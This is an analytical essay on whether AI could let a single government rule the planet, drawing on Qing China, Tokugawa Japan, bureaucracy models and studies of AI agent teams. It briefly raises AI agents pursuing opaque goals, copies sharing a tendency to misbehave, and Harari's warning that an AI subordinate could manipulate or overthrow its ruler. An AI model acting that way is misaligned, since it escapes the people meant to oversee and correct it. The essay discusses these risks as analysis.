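# Whether AI removes the information limits on governing at planetary scale

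## How information limited the size of empires

Planetary-scale government means a single authority that makes and enforces binding decisions for most of the world's people. No such authority has ever existed, and no state has governed much more than a quarter of humanity. *Size and Dynastic Decline* (Sng, 2011) estimates that China has had roughly a quarter of the world's people for most of the past two thousand years, though often under several rulers at once. The British Empire reached a similar share early in the twentieth century.

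A common explanation for the limited size of empires is that their rulers knew too little. News reached them late, much of it never arrived, and they had no good way to tell whether officials a thousand kilometres away were following orders. If that explanation is right, better ways of handling information should allow governments to rule larger territories, and some writers now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to remove the limit entirely. Whether it can depends partly on how much of the limit was due to poor information.

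### Distance and delegation

A ruler cannot be everywhere and so has to delegate. Economists call whoever delegates the principal and whoever carries out the task the agent. The agent has its own aims and knows things the principal cannot see, so it may not do what the principal asked. This principal-agent problem directly affects state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions in areas such as taxing, paying and policing.

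The problem was close to its historical worst in China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911). The emperor formally controlled almost everything. According to Sng, he appointed or ratified every official down to the county magistrate and had to approve every death sentence, and a ministry in Beijing audited local spending down to the stationery. But the empire had about 1,500 counties with one magistrate each, and that number hardly changed while the population tripled, so the average magistrate was responsible for a little over 100,000 people in 1700 and nearly 300,000 in 1850. The court could not track what each landowning household owed in tax. It set a quota for each county and left the magistrate to collect it, which gave dishonest magistrates ample room to overcharge.

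The Qing system was a form of direct rule, in which the centre governs through its own officials. Under indirect rule, the centre governs through local rulers who keep much of their autonomy, as Britain did with the princes of India. Indirect rule needs far less information, because the centre has to know little more than whether local rulers paid their tribute and stayed loyal, but it also achieves less. A planetary government could in principle use either, but the more it left to local rulers, the fewer binding decisions it would make.

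Slow messages made large empires harder to govern. When rebels took the city of Wuchang in 1853, the news took 8 days to travel the roughly 1,000 kilometres to Beijing. A highest-priority official report took 10 days to travel between Beijing and Shanghai. At the speed of the Wuchang news, a message would take more than five months to reach the far side of the Earth, and the reply would take just as long. A signal in optical fibre covers the same 20,000 kilometres in about a tenth of a second.

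There is some evidence that distance weakened government in practice. Sng found that land tax per head and the number of counties per unit of area were both higher near Beijing than far from it, even after allowing for regional differences. Large territories also vary more in crops, incomes and climate, so rulers have to allow officials some flexibility. This makes it harder to tell adaptation to local conditions from corruption, a problem that faster couriers do not solve. Sng also cites work by David Stasavage on Europe between 1250 and 1750, which found that representative assemblies worked less well in larger territories because members could not easily travel to meet.

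Delay stopped being a serious obstacle long before AI. By the early 1870s, telegraph cables linked Europe with India, China and Australia, and messages that had taken weeks took hours. The colonial empires reached their greatest extent in the age of the telegraph, but they broke up in the age of the telephone and the radio, and the number of states in the world grew. Mao Zedong, who had both technologies, told Richard Nixon that he had managed to change only "a few places in the vicinity of Beijing". The remark is weak evidence, since Mao may have been speaking modestly to another leader, but it suggests that fast messages were not enough to govern China.

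### Writing, money and the growth of states

The most systematic attempt to measure whether information held societies back is *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020). It uses Seshat, a database that codes historical and archaeological knowledge about past societies century by century. According to *Rise of the war machines*, another study built on the database, Seshat counts any independent political unit as a polity, from a single village to an empire, and samples the globe through fixed areas of roughly 100 by 100 kilometres. The 2020 study covers 285 polities from 30 regions, with 414 data points running from the Neolithic to the eve of industrialisation.

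An earlier team led by Peter Turchin had condensed 51 variables in the database into nine characteristics, including population, territory, layers of hierarchy, writing and money. The team used principal component analysis, a technique for finding the directions along which cases differ most. One direction accounted for about 77% of the variation, and along it larger societies also tended to have more officials, more texts and better money. The team interpreted this as a single path of growing complexity.

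The second direction captures only about 6% of the variation, but it contrasts information (writing, texts, money) with scale (territory, total population, population of the capital). If the two had grown in step, the average position along this direction would have stayed flat as societies became more complex. Instead it falls, rises and falls again. Societies at first grow mainly in size, then writing, records and money improve faster than size does, and then size again grows faster. Shin and colleagues call the first turning point the Scale Threshold and the second the Information Threshold, and they suggest that poor record-keeping and exchange hold a society back until it crosses the second.

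The Kansai region of Japan is one example. It was just below the Information Threshold around AD 400 and had passed it by 500. By 600 it had a national treasury, as well as a script and fiscal policies modeled on Chinese ones. Between 400 and 600, the dominant clan also greatly enlarged the area it controlled.

The evidence has real weaknesses, several of which Shin and colleagues acknowledge. They call the database "still quite small", and their main results come from reading the plots by eye. Societies begin to look alike late in the sequence, but this may only mean that the variables, which were chosen with pre-modern societies in mind, cannot capture differences at the top of the scale. The six regions from the Americas mostly do not follow the pattern, and the sample leaves out the Maya, Teotihuacan and the Aztecs. The Inca were the only American society in the sample to pass the Information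 Threshold, yet they scored very low on the information axis and kept their records on knotted cords, so a sizeable empire evidently could manage with little of what the study measures. Shin and colleagues suspect that most American societies stayed small because they lacked animals able to carry people or heavy loads, and therefore never came under pressure to develop writing. If so, size drives information as much as the reverse.

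Even if the pattern is sound, it does not obviously help the case for a planetary government. Upper Egypt was already near the second threshold around 2100 BC. In *Social Scale and Collective Computation*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original study, Kohler, Bird and Wolpert write that crossing this threshold "allows more or less unlimited growth in scale". They regard their model as tentative, according to *Development of writing may have uncorked bottleneck in 'collective computation'* (2022). But if they are right, every large state with writing and money got past the information bottleneck long ago, and something else stopped Rome and the Qing from growing further.

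A defender of the information account can reply that the Seshat variables are coarse. They record how developed a society's writing and money were, but a ruler could have plenty of both and still not know what was happening in a distant province. This objection seems fair, and it means the study is good evidence about how chiefdoms became states but rather poor evidence about what limited the size of the largest empires. The study also found no small societies with sophisticated information processing. Today there are many, including Estonia and Singapore, so the capacity to process information does not by itself make a modern state large.

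### Why China held together and Europe did not

China proper and western Europe are about the same size, at 2.8 and a little over 2.5 million square kilometres, and before 1800 rulers in both places got their news by horse and boat. Between AD 0 and 1800 a single authority ruled China for 1,008 years, whereas Europe had 37 states in 600, 61 in 900 and 114 in 1300. If information had set the limit on an empire's size, the two should have had broadly similar political histories.

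These figures come from *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018), which explains the difference by the directions enemies came from. China faced one severe threat, from the nomads of the northern steppe. Europe faced weaker threats from several sides: Vikings from the north, Arabs and later Ottomans from the south and south-east, and Magyars and Mongols from the east.

Their model represents a continent as a line from 0 to 1, with people spread evenly along it. An invader attacks from one end or both, doing damage that fades with distance from the frontier. Each ruler picks a capital and pays for an army of strength *M*, whose cost rises with the square of *M*. At distance *t* from the capital, the army's strength is *M* − β*t*², where β is how quickly strength decays with distance. A ruler who leaves too many people unprotected faces a revolution, and one whose army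 costs more than taxes bring in cannot survive.

If only one end faces a severe threat, a small state on that frontier must fund the whole defence from its own revenue while also arming against its neighbour. It may well go bankrupt where an empire, which can tax the entire line, would not. If both ends face threats, the advantage can reverse. When β is large, an empire needs an enormous army to defend two distant frontiers from one centre, and two states, each close to its own frontier, defend them more cheaply.

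Information accounts for at most part of β, and food accounts for much of the rest. Ko and colleagues cite the eleventh-century scholar Shen Kuo, who calculated that a soldier needed one porter to carry supplies for an 18-day march and three porters for a 31-day march.

The paper tests the argument on about two thousand years of Chinese history, decade by decade. An additional nomadic attack was associated with a slightly lower chance of unity in the same decade, as one would expect if invasions wreck states. But in the long run, each additional attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point higher probability of unification, and China suffered an average of 2.5 attacks per decade. To get closer to cause and effect, the paper also uses variation in the weather, since nomads attacked more often during droughts and less often during heavy rain and floods. This gives a much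 larger estimate, about 20 points, which the paper advises treating with caution because bad weather could have affected Chinese unity in other ways. For Europe, the paper lacks data by decade and relies on narrative. Rome declined as threats grew along several parts of its border, and Charlemagne's successors could not deal with Vikings, Magyars and Muslims at the same time.

Ko and colleagues acknowledge that their account cannot explain why European states kept multiplying after 1100, when outside threats had eased, or why China's periods of disunity became so much shorter in the second millennium. For these they turn to other people's explanations, including the power of the Catholic Church, the independent Italian and northern cities, and the Chinese examination system, which trained compliant officials and weakened the great local families. The examination system was also a partial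 remedy for the principal-agent problem, so the military and informational accounts overlap more than they conflict.

Empires also broke up for reasons that had little to do with what the ruler knew. Charlemagne's grandsons divided his empire among themselves in 843. Money could also run short. Qing tax revenue peaked early in the eighteenth century and then shrank while the economy kept growing, although Sng traces this to officials whom the court could not monitor, which makes it indirectly an information failure.

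It seems safest to treat information as one limit among several, and probably not the one that decided whether a given empire held together. Extrapolating to the planet is also difficult because, in Ko and colleagues' account, a common enemy pressed China into unity, and a world government would have no enemy outside it. Their model does imply a benefit from unity without such an enemy, since a single ruler with no rivals can save the cost of armies. However, the model takes the number of states as given and does not explain how separate states would merge.

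### Harari's claim about AI

The historian Yuval Noah Harari made the best-known argument that AI favours centralised rule. *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (Harari, 2018) describes democracy and dictatorship as, at bottom, "two different data-processing systems". Democracy spreads information and decisions among many people, while dictatorship concentrates them in one place. With twentieth-century technology, concentrating them was inefficient because nobody at the centre could process everything fast enough to decide well, and Harari counts this among the reasons the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. But machine learning improves with more data, so Harari argues that a government with all the information about a billion people in one database would get better algorithms than a society with partial records on a million. The main handicap of authoritarian regimes "may become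 their decisive advantage".

In Martin's (2026) summary of *Nexus* (2024) in *AI futures*, Harari argues that slow communication limited Rome's control over its population, so agents ran the places far from the capital. Large-scale political systems, he argues, became possible only with printing and later radio. In an interview about the book, SpotMedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari suggests that replacing Soviet-style functionaries with AIs might make centralised networks superior.

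Harari is more careful about the claim that AI favors dictatorship than many who repeat it. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he answers "We don't know yet" when asked how AI will affect democracy and dictatorship, and he calls the advantage to dictatorship a "prominent hypothesis". He has two reservations. A central AI will still make mistakes, and a dictatorship has no courts, free press or opposition to correct them. Powerful subordinates also overthrew or manipulated dozens of Roman emperors, so a dictator should fear an AI subordinate cleverer than any of them. In an earlier interview with National Geographic (2018), he compared the contest to a pendulum and said that no law of nature makes either system win.

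This hypothesis does not establish that AI would make planetary-scale government possible, for two reasons. First, the Soviet comparison concerns processing information rather than transmitting it, since Moscow had telephones. It also assumes that the relevant facts could reach the centre if someone there had time to read them, which the economist Friedrich Hayek denied. Second, the essay compares national governments with one another. Running its own territory better does not give a state control of anyone else's, and its neighbours can buy AI too.

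"Processing information" also covers several jobs that have little in common, and AI could do well at one while making no difference to another. In terms of the Qing court they are roughly these:

- Carrying messages, where cables had already removed most of the delay.
- Directing officials. An order from Beijing went through province, circuit and prefecture on its way to the county, and could lose something at each stage.
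- Keeping officials honest. A magistrate might understand the order perfectly well and ignore it.
- Knowing local conditions, such as who actually farmed which field and what it yielded that year.
- Predicting effects. Complete knowledge of this year's harvest would not have told the emperor what a new tax would do to the next one.
- Winning consent from the governed, and for a planetary government also from the states that it would have to absorb.

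Consent is a separate problem from the others, which concern whether a planetary government could know and command enough to function. Even if it could, people and states might refuse to accept it.

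## How orders and reports degrade through layers of officials

The Qing court needed layers of offices between itself and the counties because nobody could direct 1,500 magistrates in person. Every superior has a limited span of control, the number of subordinates he or she can direct and check. An organisation that outgrows one span has to add layers of managers as it grows, so messages between the top and the bottom pass through more people.

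### Why long chains lose information

Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, called the result "whispering down the lane", after the children's game. In his account, messages can become distorted without anyone lying. According to Econlib's summary of his work on bureaucracy, he argued that errors grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain, and also grow with the complexity of the message.

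Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, argued that officials also have reasons to distort reports and orders. They want promotion, income or a quiet life, and some are devoted to a particular policy. So their reports tend to be too optimistic and too close to what they already believe or want, and they interpret orders in ways that suit themselves or their section. Downs thought that in an organisation with many layers, junior officials may spend much of their time on actions "completely unrelated to the goals of top-level officials". The paper presents these claims as hypotheses and gives no data.

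Some experimental evidence exists for the innocent kind of error. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had people pass on stories and drawings, each working only from the previous person's version. After eighteen people had redrawn an owl, it was recognisably a cat. But an official can reread a written order or ask what it means, so these experiments probably overstate how much information an office would lose.

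### Williamson's model at planetary scale

*Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) turned Bartlett's finding into a model of how large a firm can grow. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) restates the model in detail. Let *a* be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out, with the rest being control loss. If every manager has a span of *s* subordinates, one layer of managers can direct *s* workers, two layers *s*², and *L* layers *s*^*L*. An organisation with *N* front-line workers therefore needs about log *N* / log *s* layers, rounded up. If each layer passes on the same fraction *a*, the front-line workers carry out *a*^*L* of the intentions set at the top.

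In a firm, control loss eventually makes growth unprofitable. A new layer multiplies the number of workers by *s* but multiplies useful output by only *a* × *s*, so the wage bill grows faster than output. This limit does not apply to governments because, as Downs pointed out, bureaus do not sell most of what they produce. A bureau can keep growing long after it has become ineffective.

To apply the model to the planet, suppose that every hundred people need one front-line official. Eight billion people would then need 80 million officials. The table also shows two smaller populations for comparison.

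| Population | Front-line officials | Span | Layers | Surviving at 90% per layer | Surviving at 99% per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 million | 800,000 | 7 | 7 | 48% | 93% |
| 1.4 billion | 14 million | 7 | 9 | 39% | 91% |
| 8 billion | 80 million | 7 | 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 8 billion | 80 million | 1,000 | 3 | 73% | 97% |

Widening each manager's span from 7 to 1,000 subordinates raises the share of a message that survives from 35% to 73%. It also cuts the number of managers from about 13 million to about 80,000. Better transmission helps even more. With 99% fidelity at each layer, more of a message survives ten layers than survives three layers at 90%.

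The table also suggests that control loss is a weak explanation for the absence of a planetary government. Because the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the population, the planet needs only one more layer than a country the size of India. If messages decayed badly enough to make the planet ungovernable, India would be nearly ungovernable too. (India is a federation, so fewer orders have to pass through every layer, but a planetary government could be one as well.) Even ten layers would not be far outside experience. *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, Canbäck's 2002 thesis, reported that no American business had more than ten levels or more than a million employees. A planetary administration would therefore have far more employees than any of these businesses, but not many more layers.

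The least plausible assumption behind these results is that fidelity stays at 90% however many subordinates each manager has. A human manager with a 40-hour week has nearly six hours for each of seven subordinates, but less than two and a half minutes for each of 1,000. The flat hierarchy would do no better than the tall one if its fidelity fell below about 70% per layer. The main reason to think AI might make very wide spans workable is that operators can run more copies of the software when one copy doesn't have enough time.

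The assumption that every supervisor has the same number of subordinates matters less. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* concludes that supervisors should generally have more subordinates towards the bottom, but giving front-line supervisors 50 each would remove only one layer from the planetary hierarchy.

Williamson also assumed that nobody repairs a garbled message. The economists Marris and Mueller objected that good monitoring could reduce errors along the chain, in which case organisations could grow indefinitely. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. This is true if the chain is the superior's only source of information, but a minister can also telephone a district office or visit one unannounced. For this reason, Downs thought duplicate channels and ways to bypass the middle layers were necessary, even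 though they looked inefficient.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if everyone in it is honest. They simulated a boss and an obedient worker exchanging orders and reports, and control collapsed within 100 rounds in eight of ten runs. But an earlier version of the simulation, in which the quality of reports fell in proportion to the quality of the boss's requests, produced no collapse. They considered this unrealistic and raised the relationship to the power of 1.2, citing experiments in Bartlett's tradition. Because the result depends so heavily on one exponent, it is not strong evidence that collapse is inevitable.

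Not every message has to pass through every layer. A ministry can publish a tax rule so that all its officials read the same text, and printing made this possible long before AI. This prevents copying errors, but officials may still disagree about what the text means.

### Passing up only the exceptions

Most cases need not reach the top. In the economist Luis Garicano's theory of knowledge hierarchies, front-line workers settle routine cases and pass up only those they cannot solve, which saves the experts' scarce time for hard cases. The Qing system similarly left everyday disputes to magistrates and sent death sentences to the emperor, although it selected cases by seriousness instead of difficulty.

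*Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) surveys the supporting evidence, which comes from companies. In American law firms, for instance, more knowledgeable managers lead larger teams. It is less clear whether the theory fits governments equally well, since an official may prefer to hide a difficult case.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) adds AI to this theory. In its model, a worker solves a share *z* of cases alone, and each request for help takes up a share *h* of a more knowledgeable person's time. One such problem-solver can therefore support *n* = 1/(*h*(1 − *z*)) workers. In the paper's illustrations *h* is one half, so a problem-solver can support between three and four AI agents that solve 42.5% of cases alone, or about 13 that solve 85%. With the same *h*, supporting 1,000 agents would require each to solve 99.8%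 of its cases alone. The span of control therefore depends on how much the front line can handle and how quickly problem-solvers can help, and AI could improve both.

The model treats AI as a supply of identical agents with a fixed level of knowledge. If the agents know about as much as front-line workers, they take over routine work and some humans move up into problem-solving. The most expert humans may then have smaller teams, because their AI subordinates need help more often than the people they replaced. If the agents know as much as the problem-solvers, some humans move down into routine work, and the remaining human problem-solvers supervise larger teams.

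No firm in the model uses AI at both levels, since an AI supervisor could solve only the cases that its AI subordinates had already solved. Similarly, if a single AI governed the planet, stacking copies of it in layers would add nothing to its knowledge. The layers would be useful only for other reasons, such as dividing up the work or catching mistakes. Ide and Talamàs also consider a world where computing power is so abundant that everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed. The most knowledgeable humans still handle the cases that AI cannot solve, but this depends on the assumption that such cases exist.

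### Copies of one leader

In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google run by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The human Pichai cannot oversee 200,000 employees and has to rely on filtered reports. Copies of the AI could replace all 30,000 middle managers, set the strategy for every product and review every change to the code. They would then send what they had learned back to a central "mega-Sundar" through summaries, the models' internal representations or direct edits to its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Patel expects such a firm to have almost no miscommunication and no employees with aims of their own.

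In Williamson's terms, *a* would be close to 1, and *s* would depend on the computing budget. Downs offers some support for this. He argued that a bureau costs less to run when its members share goals, and that changing people's deeper goals is expensive and risky. Copying a leader would avoid the need to change them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, similarly expect AI to relax the limits that human attention places on a central office.

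Patel is only "25% sure" that the essay roughly describes how such firms would work. He also accepts an argument by the writer Gwern Branwen that planning inside an organisation needs some outside measure of success. For a company this measure is profit and loss, and a company that grew too large might drift away from what its customers wanted. A planetary government would have no obvious equivalent, because it would sell little of what it produced and have no neighbours whose results its citizens could compare with their own.

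Patel also expects one principal-agent problem to get worse. The AI leader would know everything about its company, while the shareholders would know "roughly nothing". In a planetary government, the public and any nominal human rulers would be in the shareholders' position, except that they could not sell their shares and leave.

Perfect transmission may not be desirable. Patel suggests in a footnote that AIs might do better to keep communicating in discrete units, much as people use words, because compressing information forces the sender to work out what matters. A leader who received everything that 80 million officials saw would still have to work out what matters.

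### How teams of AI agents perform

Existing AI teams offer a partial test of whether copies can coordinate without loss. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents reporting to a coordinator, agents talking to one another, and agents with a coordinator and some direct contact. The study tested 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Teams and single agents had equal computing budgets, so a team could not do better just by using more computing power.

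The results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63% against 35% for a single agent, a relative gain of 81%. The work was easy to divide, with different agents looking into different sources at once. On a planning task in Minecraft, where each step depends on the previous one, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams with a coordinator split a job with only a few steps into separate roles for looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting the object, though a single agent could do all of it directly. On software engineering, all the teams did slightly worse than a single agent, and on web browsing the best team did 9% better.

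Coordination also added overhead compared with a single agent. It ranged from 58% for agents working separately to 515% for the combined design, and was 285% for teams under a coordinator. Kim and colleagues explain that a single agent keeps everything it has seen in one place, whereas a team has to compress this information into messages and loses some of it. This is control loss in Williamson's sense, and it occurred even though the agents had no career interests.

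A coordinator did limit the damage from errors. By one measure, agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. Other papers, including *SPD-RAG* (2026), repeat these figures, which estimate the extra computation that coordination failures caused and are easy to misread as failure rates. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

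None of this refutes Patel, who was writing about much more capable systems that could exchange internal representations directly. The study's models, from the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old. The fixed budget also left each team member with less computation than a single agent had, and a wealthy government could relax that limit. But better models will not necessarily favour teams. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks.

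For government, the distinction between separable and interdependent work is probably more useful than any of the percentages. Eight billion benefit claims are mostly separate, so AI agents could process them in parallel with few messages between them. Allocating one river's water among farms, cities and power stations is interdependent work, and more agents might make it harder. *SPD-RAG* mentions a layered system in which up to 590 agents cooperated, which shows that large teams can run but not that they can settle problems like water allocation.

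### What still limits the top

Even if AI eliminated control loss, a ruler would still have to decide what he or she wanted. Williamson's *a* measures how much of a superior's intention a subordinate carries out, but superiors have no intentions about cases they have never considered. An AI official could guess, but the guess would reflect its training as well as the ruler's wishes. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that machine learning tends to make the goals of AI agents opaque, so that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Copies of one system would at least resemble one another, but they would also share its faults, including any tendency to misbehave.

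Conflicts between aims also end up at the top. In 2002 Google's founders tried eliminating the company's engineering managers. According to *Organisational architecture and decision making*, the experiment lasted only a few months because too many people took expense reports and personal disputes straight to Larry Page. An AI could have handled the expense reports, but a dispute between two officials who are both following their instructions is harder to settle. If one must expand irrigation and the other must protect a river, someone has to decide which aim matters more. If 80 million officials each dealt with 20 cases a day and sent one in a million to the top, 1,600 would arrive every day. An AI could decide all of them, but human rulers would then have delegated the choice of aims as well as the work of carrying them out.

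AI could probably help most with checking results. Tullock favoured reviewing subordinates' work at random and without warning, and AI greatly reduces the work such reviews take. But a second source of information is only useful if it fails in different ways from the first, and two copies of one model are likely to miss the same things. Downs observed that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to generate another. Checking 80 million officials without relying on the AI that directed them would itself require a very large organisation.

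## Why distant officials could exploit their position

A distant official may receive an order intact and still choose not to obey it. He may also use his authority to enrich himself, as many Qing magistrates did. Williamson's control loss can happen even when everyone is honest, whereas extortion depends on what an official stands to gain and how likely the ruler is to find out.

### What it costs to keep an official honest

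The standard analysis comes from Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. An official earns a wage *w*, could earn *v* in another job, and has the opportunity to steal an amount *b*. If he steals, the ruler catches him with probability *p*, and he loses both the money and the post and goes back to earning *v*. Otherwise he keeps the wage and the money. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, writes the point at which honesty and theft pay equally well as

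*w* = *pv* + (1 − *p*)(*b* + *w*)

which rearranges to

*w* − *v* = *b*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The left-hand side is the wage premium, which is how much more the post pays than the official could earn elsewhere. The official stays honest only if the premium is at least as large as the right-hand side. If the ruler catches 5% of thefts, the premium has to be at least 19 times the amount at stake. The minimum falls to 1 times that amount if the ruler catches 50%, and to about 0.11 times at 90%.

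Sng cites an estimate that the average Qing magistrate in the early nineteenth century made 30,000 taels of silver a year on top of official pay of at most about 2,300. If *b* was 30,000 taels and the court caught one thief in twenty, keeping all 1,500 magistrates honest would have cost 855 million taels a year, more than twenty times the state's silver revenue. If the court caught nine in ten, it would have cost about 5 million taels, or an eighth of that revenue.

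This is probably the clearest argument that monitoring technology could remove a limit on governing at a distance, since it would make honest officials fairly cheap instead of unaffordable. The calculation is crude, though. The estimate of magistrates' income is uncertain, and some informal levies covered the expenses of running the office. The formula also describes only a single decision. An official with a long career ahead would lose many years of premium pay if caught, so a smaller annual premium might be enough.

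Becker and Stigler also proposed a way to manage with little monitoring. The state could sell the post for the value of the wage premium, so that the official earned only the market wage overall but would still lose a lot if dismissed, and it could then audit very rarely. But Olken points out that a state that has already collected large entry fees has a reason to dismiss officials who have done nothing wrong.

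Harsher punishment is another substitute for detection. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* notes that a "burn them in oil" solution arises naturally in some principal-agent models, but that ideas of fairness and constitutional limits prevent governments from using it. In Sng's model, even an emperor has to limit penalties, because he sometimes punishes honest officials by mistake and they will leave if the risk becomes too great. The largest penalty he can impose is inversely proportional to the rate of false accusations, so halving that rate would let him double the penalty.

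Accuracy therefore matters as much as coverage. The planetary administration imagined earlier had 80 million front-line officials. If nearly all of them were honest and an AI system wrongly flagged 1% of the honest ones, it would flag almost 800,000 innocent people each time it checked the whole workforce.

The probability *p* is the chance that the ruler catches *and* dismisses the thief, not just the chance that somebody is watching. Dismissal requires proof and a willingness to act on it. In one Indonesian experiment, about a fifth of the money still went missing when villages knew they would be audited.

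The chance of detection may also depend on how honest other officials are. Olken gives an example in which *p* equals 1 − *c*, where *c* is the share of officials who are corrupt. The required premium becomes *b* × *c*/(1 − *c*), which is 0.11 times *b* when a tenth of officials are corrupt and 9 times *b* when nine-tenths are. The same wage could therefore sustain a mostly honest administration or a mostly corrupt one, and a temporary crackdown could have permanent effects. Automated monitoring might help because it doesn't rely on colleagues to report one another, but if the people who receive its findings are corrupt, they can still ignore them.

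### How extortion weakened the Qing state

In Sng's model, poor monitoring leaves the ruler short of money and taxpayers worse off. The ruler sets a tax rate τ, and officials collect the tax and add a surcharge θ for themselves. They choose the surcharge by weighing the extra income against the risk of punishment. When the ruler's information is poor, that risk rises only slowly with the surcharge, so officials take more. Only peasants pay the surcharge, because the local elite could complain directly to the ruler.

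Peasants revolt if the ruler's tax τ plus officials' theft θ exceeds some limit *r*. An individual official has little reason to hold back, since his restraint will not prevent a revolt if the others keep stealing. The ruler therefore has to set τ low enough to leave room for the theft he expects. Suppose peasants will tolerate losing 30% of their output. If officials take 10%, the ruler can take 20%, but if officials take 20%, he can take only 10%. Peasants lose 30% in both cases, so a state can collect very little even when its people are heavily burdened.

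Sng and Moriguchi (2014), in *Asia's little divergence*, extend the model by making audits less likely as a territory grows. Suppose an official who can tax output *Y* chooses a surcharge θ. The chance of an audit is *A*, the chance that an audit detects the extortion is θ², and the fine is *X*. The official's best surcharge is then θ = *Y*/(2*AX*), so halving the chance of an audit or doubling output doubles the surcharge.

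Economic growth therefore raises the ruler's revenue at first, because there is more to tax. In this simple case, revenue peaks when officials are taking half of what the peasants will tolerate. Further growth then reduces it, because officials can also steal more.

Qing revenue followed this pattern. By Sng's estimate, the state collected enough to feed and clothe 9.6% of the population in 1685, 5.4% in 1753 and 2.3% in 1848. The decline began well before the rebellions and the Opium War, so they cannot have started it.

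The model also accounts for Sng's finding, from 1820 data, that land taxes were lighter and counties sparser far from Beijing. The county pattern holds even without the prefectures more than 2,000 kilometres away. It disappears when distance is measured from Kaifeng or Nanjing, two earlier capitals, so the Qing probably had not just inherited an earlier dynasty's county layout. Sng also cites the anthropologist William Skinner, who observed that three rival empires in the sixth century had about 2,300 counties between them, while the Sui dynasty had 1,255 after reunifying China.

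None of these tests measures corruption directly. Taxes might also have been lower in distant provinces because it cost more to carry grain and silver to Beijing. Distance alone also cannot explain why the Qing later collected so much less than the Ming, who governed much the same core territory with similar technology and collected about 10% of agrarian output before 1600. Sng attributes the difference to population growth. This is plausible because the Qing were still collecting a good deal in 1685, but it means the model fits the facts only with both size and growth.

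### The comparison with Japan

Tokugawa Japan (1600–1868) is a useful comparison with China because both countries depended on small-scale farming, shared the Confucian ideal of benevolent rule and had long periods without wars between rival states within their borders. The shogun, Japan's military ruler, governed about 15% of the arable land himself and left the rest to some 260 local lords. Sng and Moriguchi compare the shogun's own domain with China proper, which was almost 90 times larger.

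The shogun had 40 to 50 magistrates, who reported directly to his cabinet, while the Qing emperor had 1,500 magistrates under several layers of officials. Around 1840 the shogunate's revenue was more than 15% of the national income of its domain, compared with at most 2% in China. Corruption also seems to have been much lower in Japan. A well-known magistrate of the 1790s estimated that villagers spent about 1% of agricultural output on bribing and entertaining officials. In one of the worst cases the shogunate prosecuted, bribes came to about 13% of a village's output. One estimate for China as a whole in the mid-nineteenth century is more than 20%, although any such figure is partly guesswork.

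Tokugawa Japan and Qing China used similar methods to monitor officials, including audits, censors who reported on local officials, and petitions from the public. In 1720 the shogun set up petition boxes in major cities. His government investigated each petition and punished people who made false statements. The system lasted until the end of the regime. The Qianlong and Jiaqing emperors also encouraged petitions, but they received far more than they could investigate and soon reversed the policy. Some petitioners then killed themselves outside the palace gates to draw attention to their complaints.

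AI could help a good deal with sorting and comparing millions of petitions. But the Qing also had to find out whether an accusation was true, often by questioning villagers who were afraid of the magistrate.

The comparison is suggestive, but Japan also differed from China in other ways. The shogunate taxed whole villages, which divided the bill among their households, so magistrates had few opportunities to extort individual peasants. It also assessed land in rice throughout the country, while Chinese taxpayers paid in silver, copper and various crops at rates that magistrates could manipulate. Sng and Moriguchi reply that China had tried collective village taxation under the Ming, and that it broke down when people migrated to the large internal frontiers. They may well be right, but in that case size weakened the state partly through migration, which better monitoring of officials would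 not have prevented.

Even if the theory is correct, it explains why large states were weak better than it explains why they were not larger. The Qing still collected far more total revenue than the shogunate, so an emperor who wanted money could reasonably prefer a huge, badly monitored territory to a small, well-monitored one. On this account, a planetary government that monitored its officials as poorly as the Qing did could exist, but it would collect little tax per person and could do little for anyone.

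### Why a ruler might prefer not to know

Russia does not fit the argument from size well. It was even larger than China, yet according to figures in *The Paradox of Power* (Ma and Rubin, 2018), its tax revenue per head rose from 6.4 to 8.3 days of an unskilled worker's wages between the first and second halves of the eighteenth century, while China's fell from 2.3 to 1.3.

Ma and Rubin think the Qing had little revenue because the emperor had too much power. Nothing stopped him from seizing officials' property, so they could not trust him to let them keep a high salary. If he could see how much they had, they would expect him to take it when he next needed money.

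In the model, a ruler sets a tax target and a wage, and decides whether to monitor the official. The official collects taxes, and the ruler then decides whether to dismiss him and confiscate what he has. Suppose dismissing an official costs the ruler 10 and nobody will do the job for less than 30. A ruler who sees all of the official's income gains by dismissing him and confiscating it whenever it exceeds 10. The official knows this and refuses to serve. But a ruler who cannot see the income has no reason to pay for a dismissal, so the official can take 30 from taxpayers and expect to keep it.

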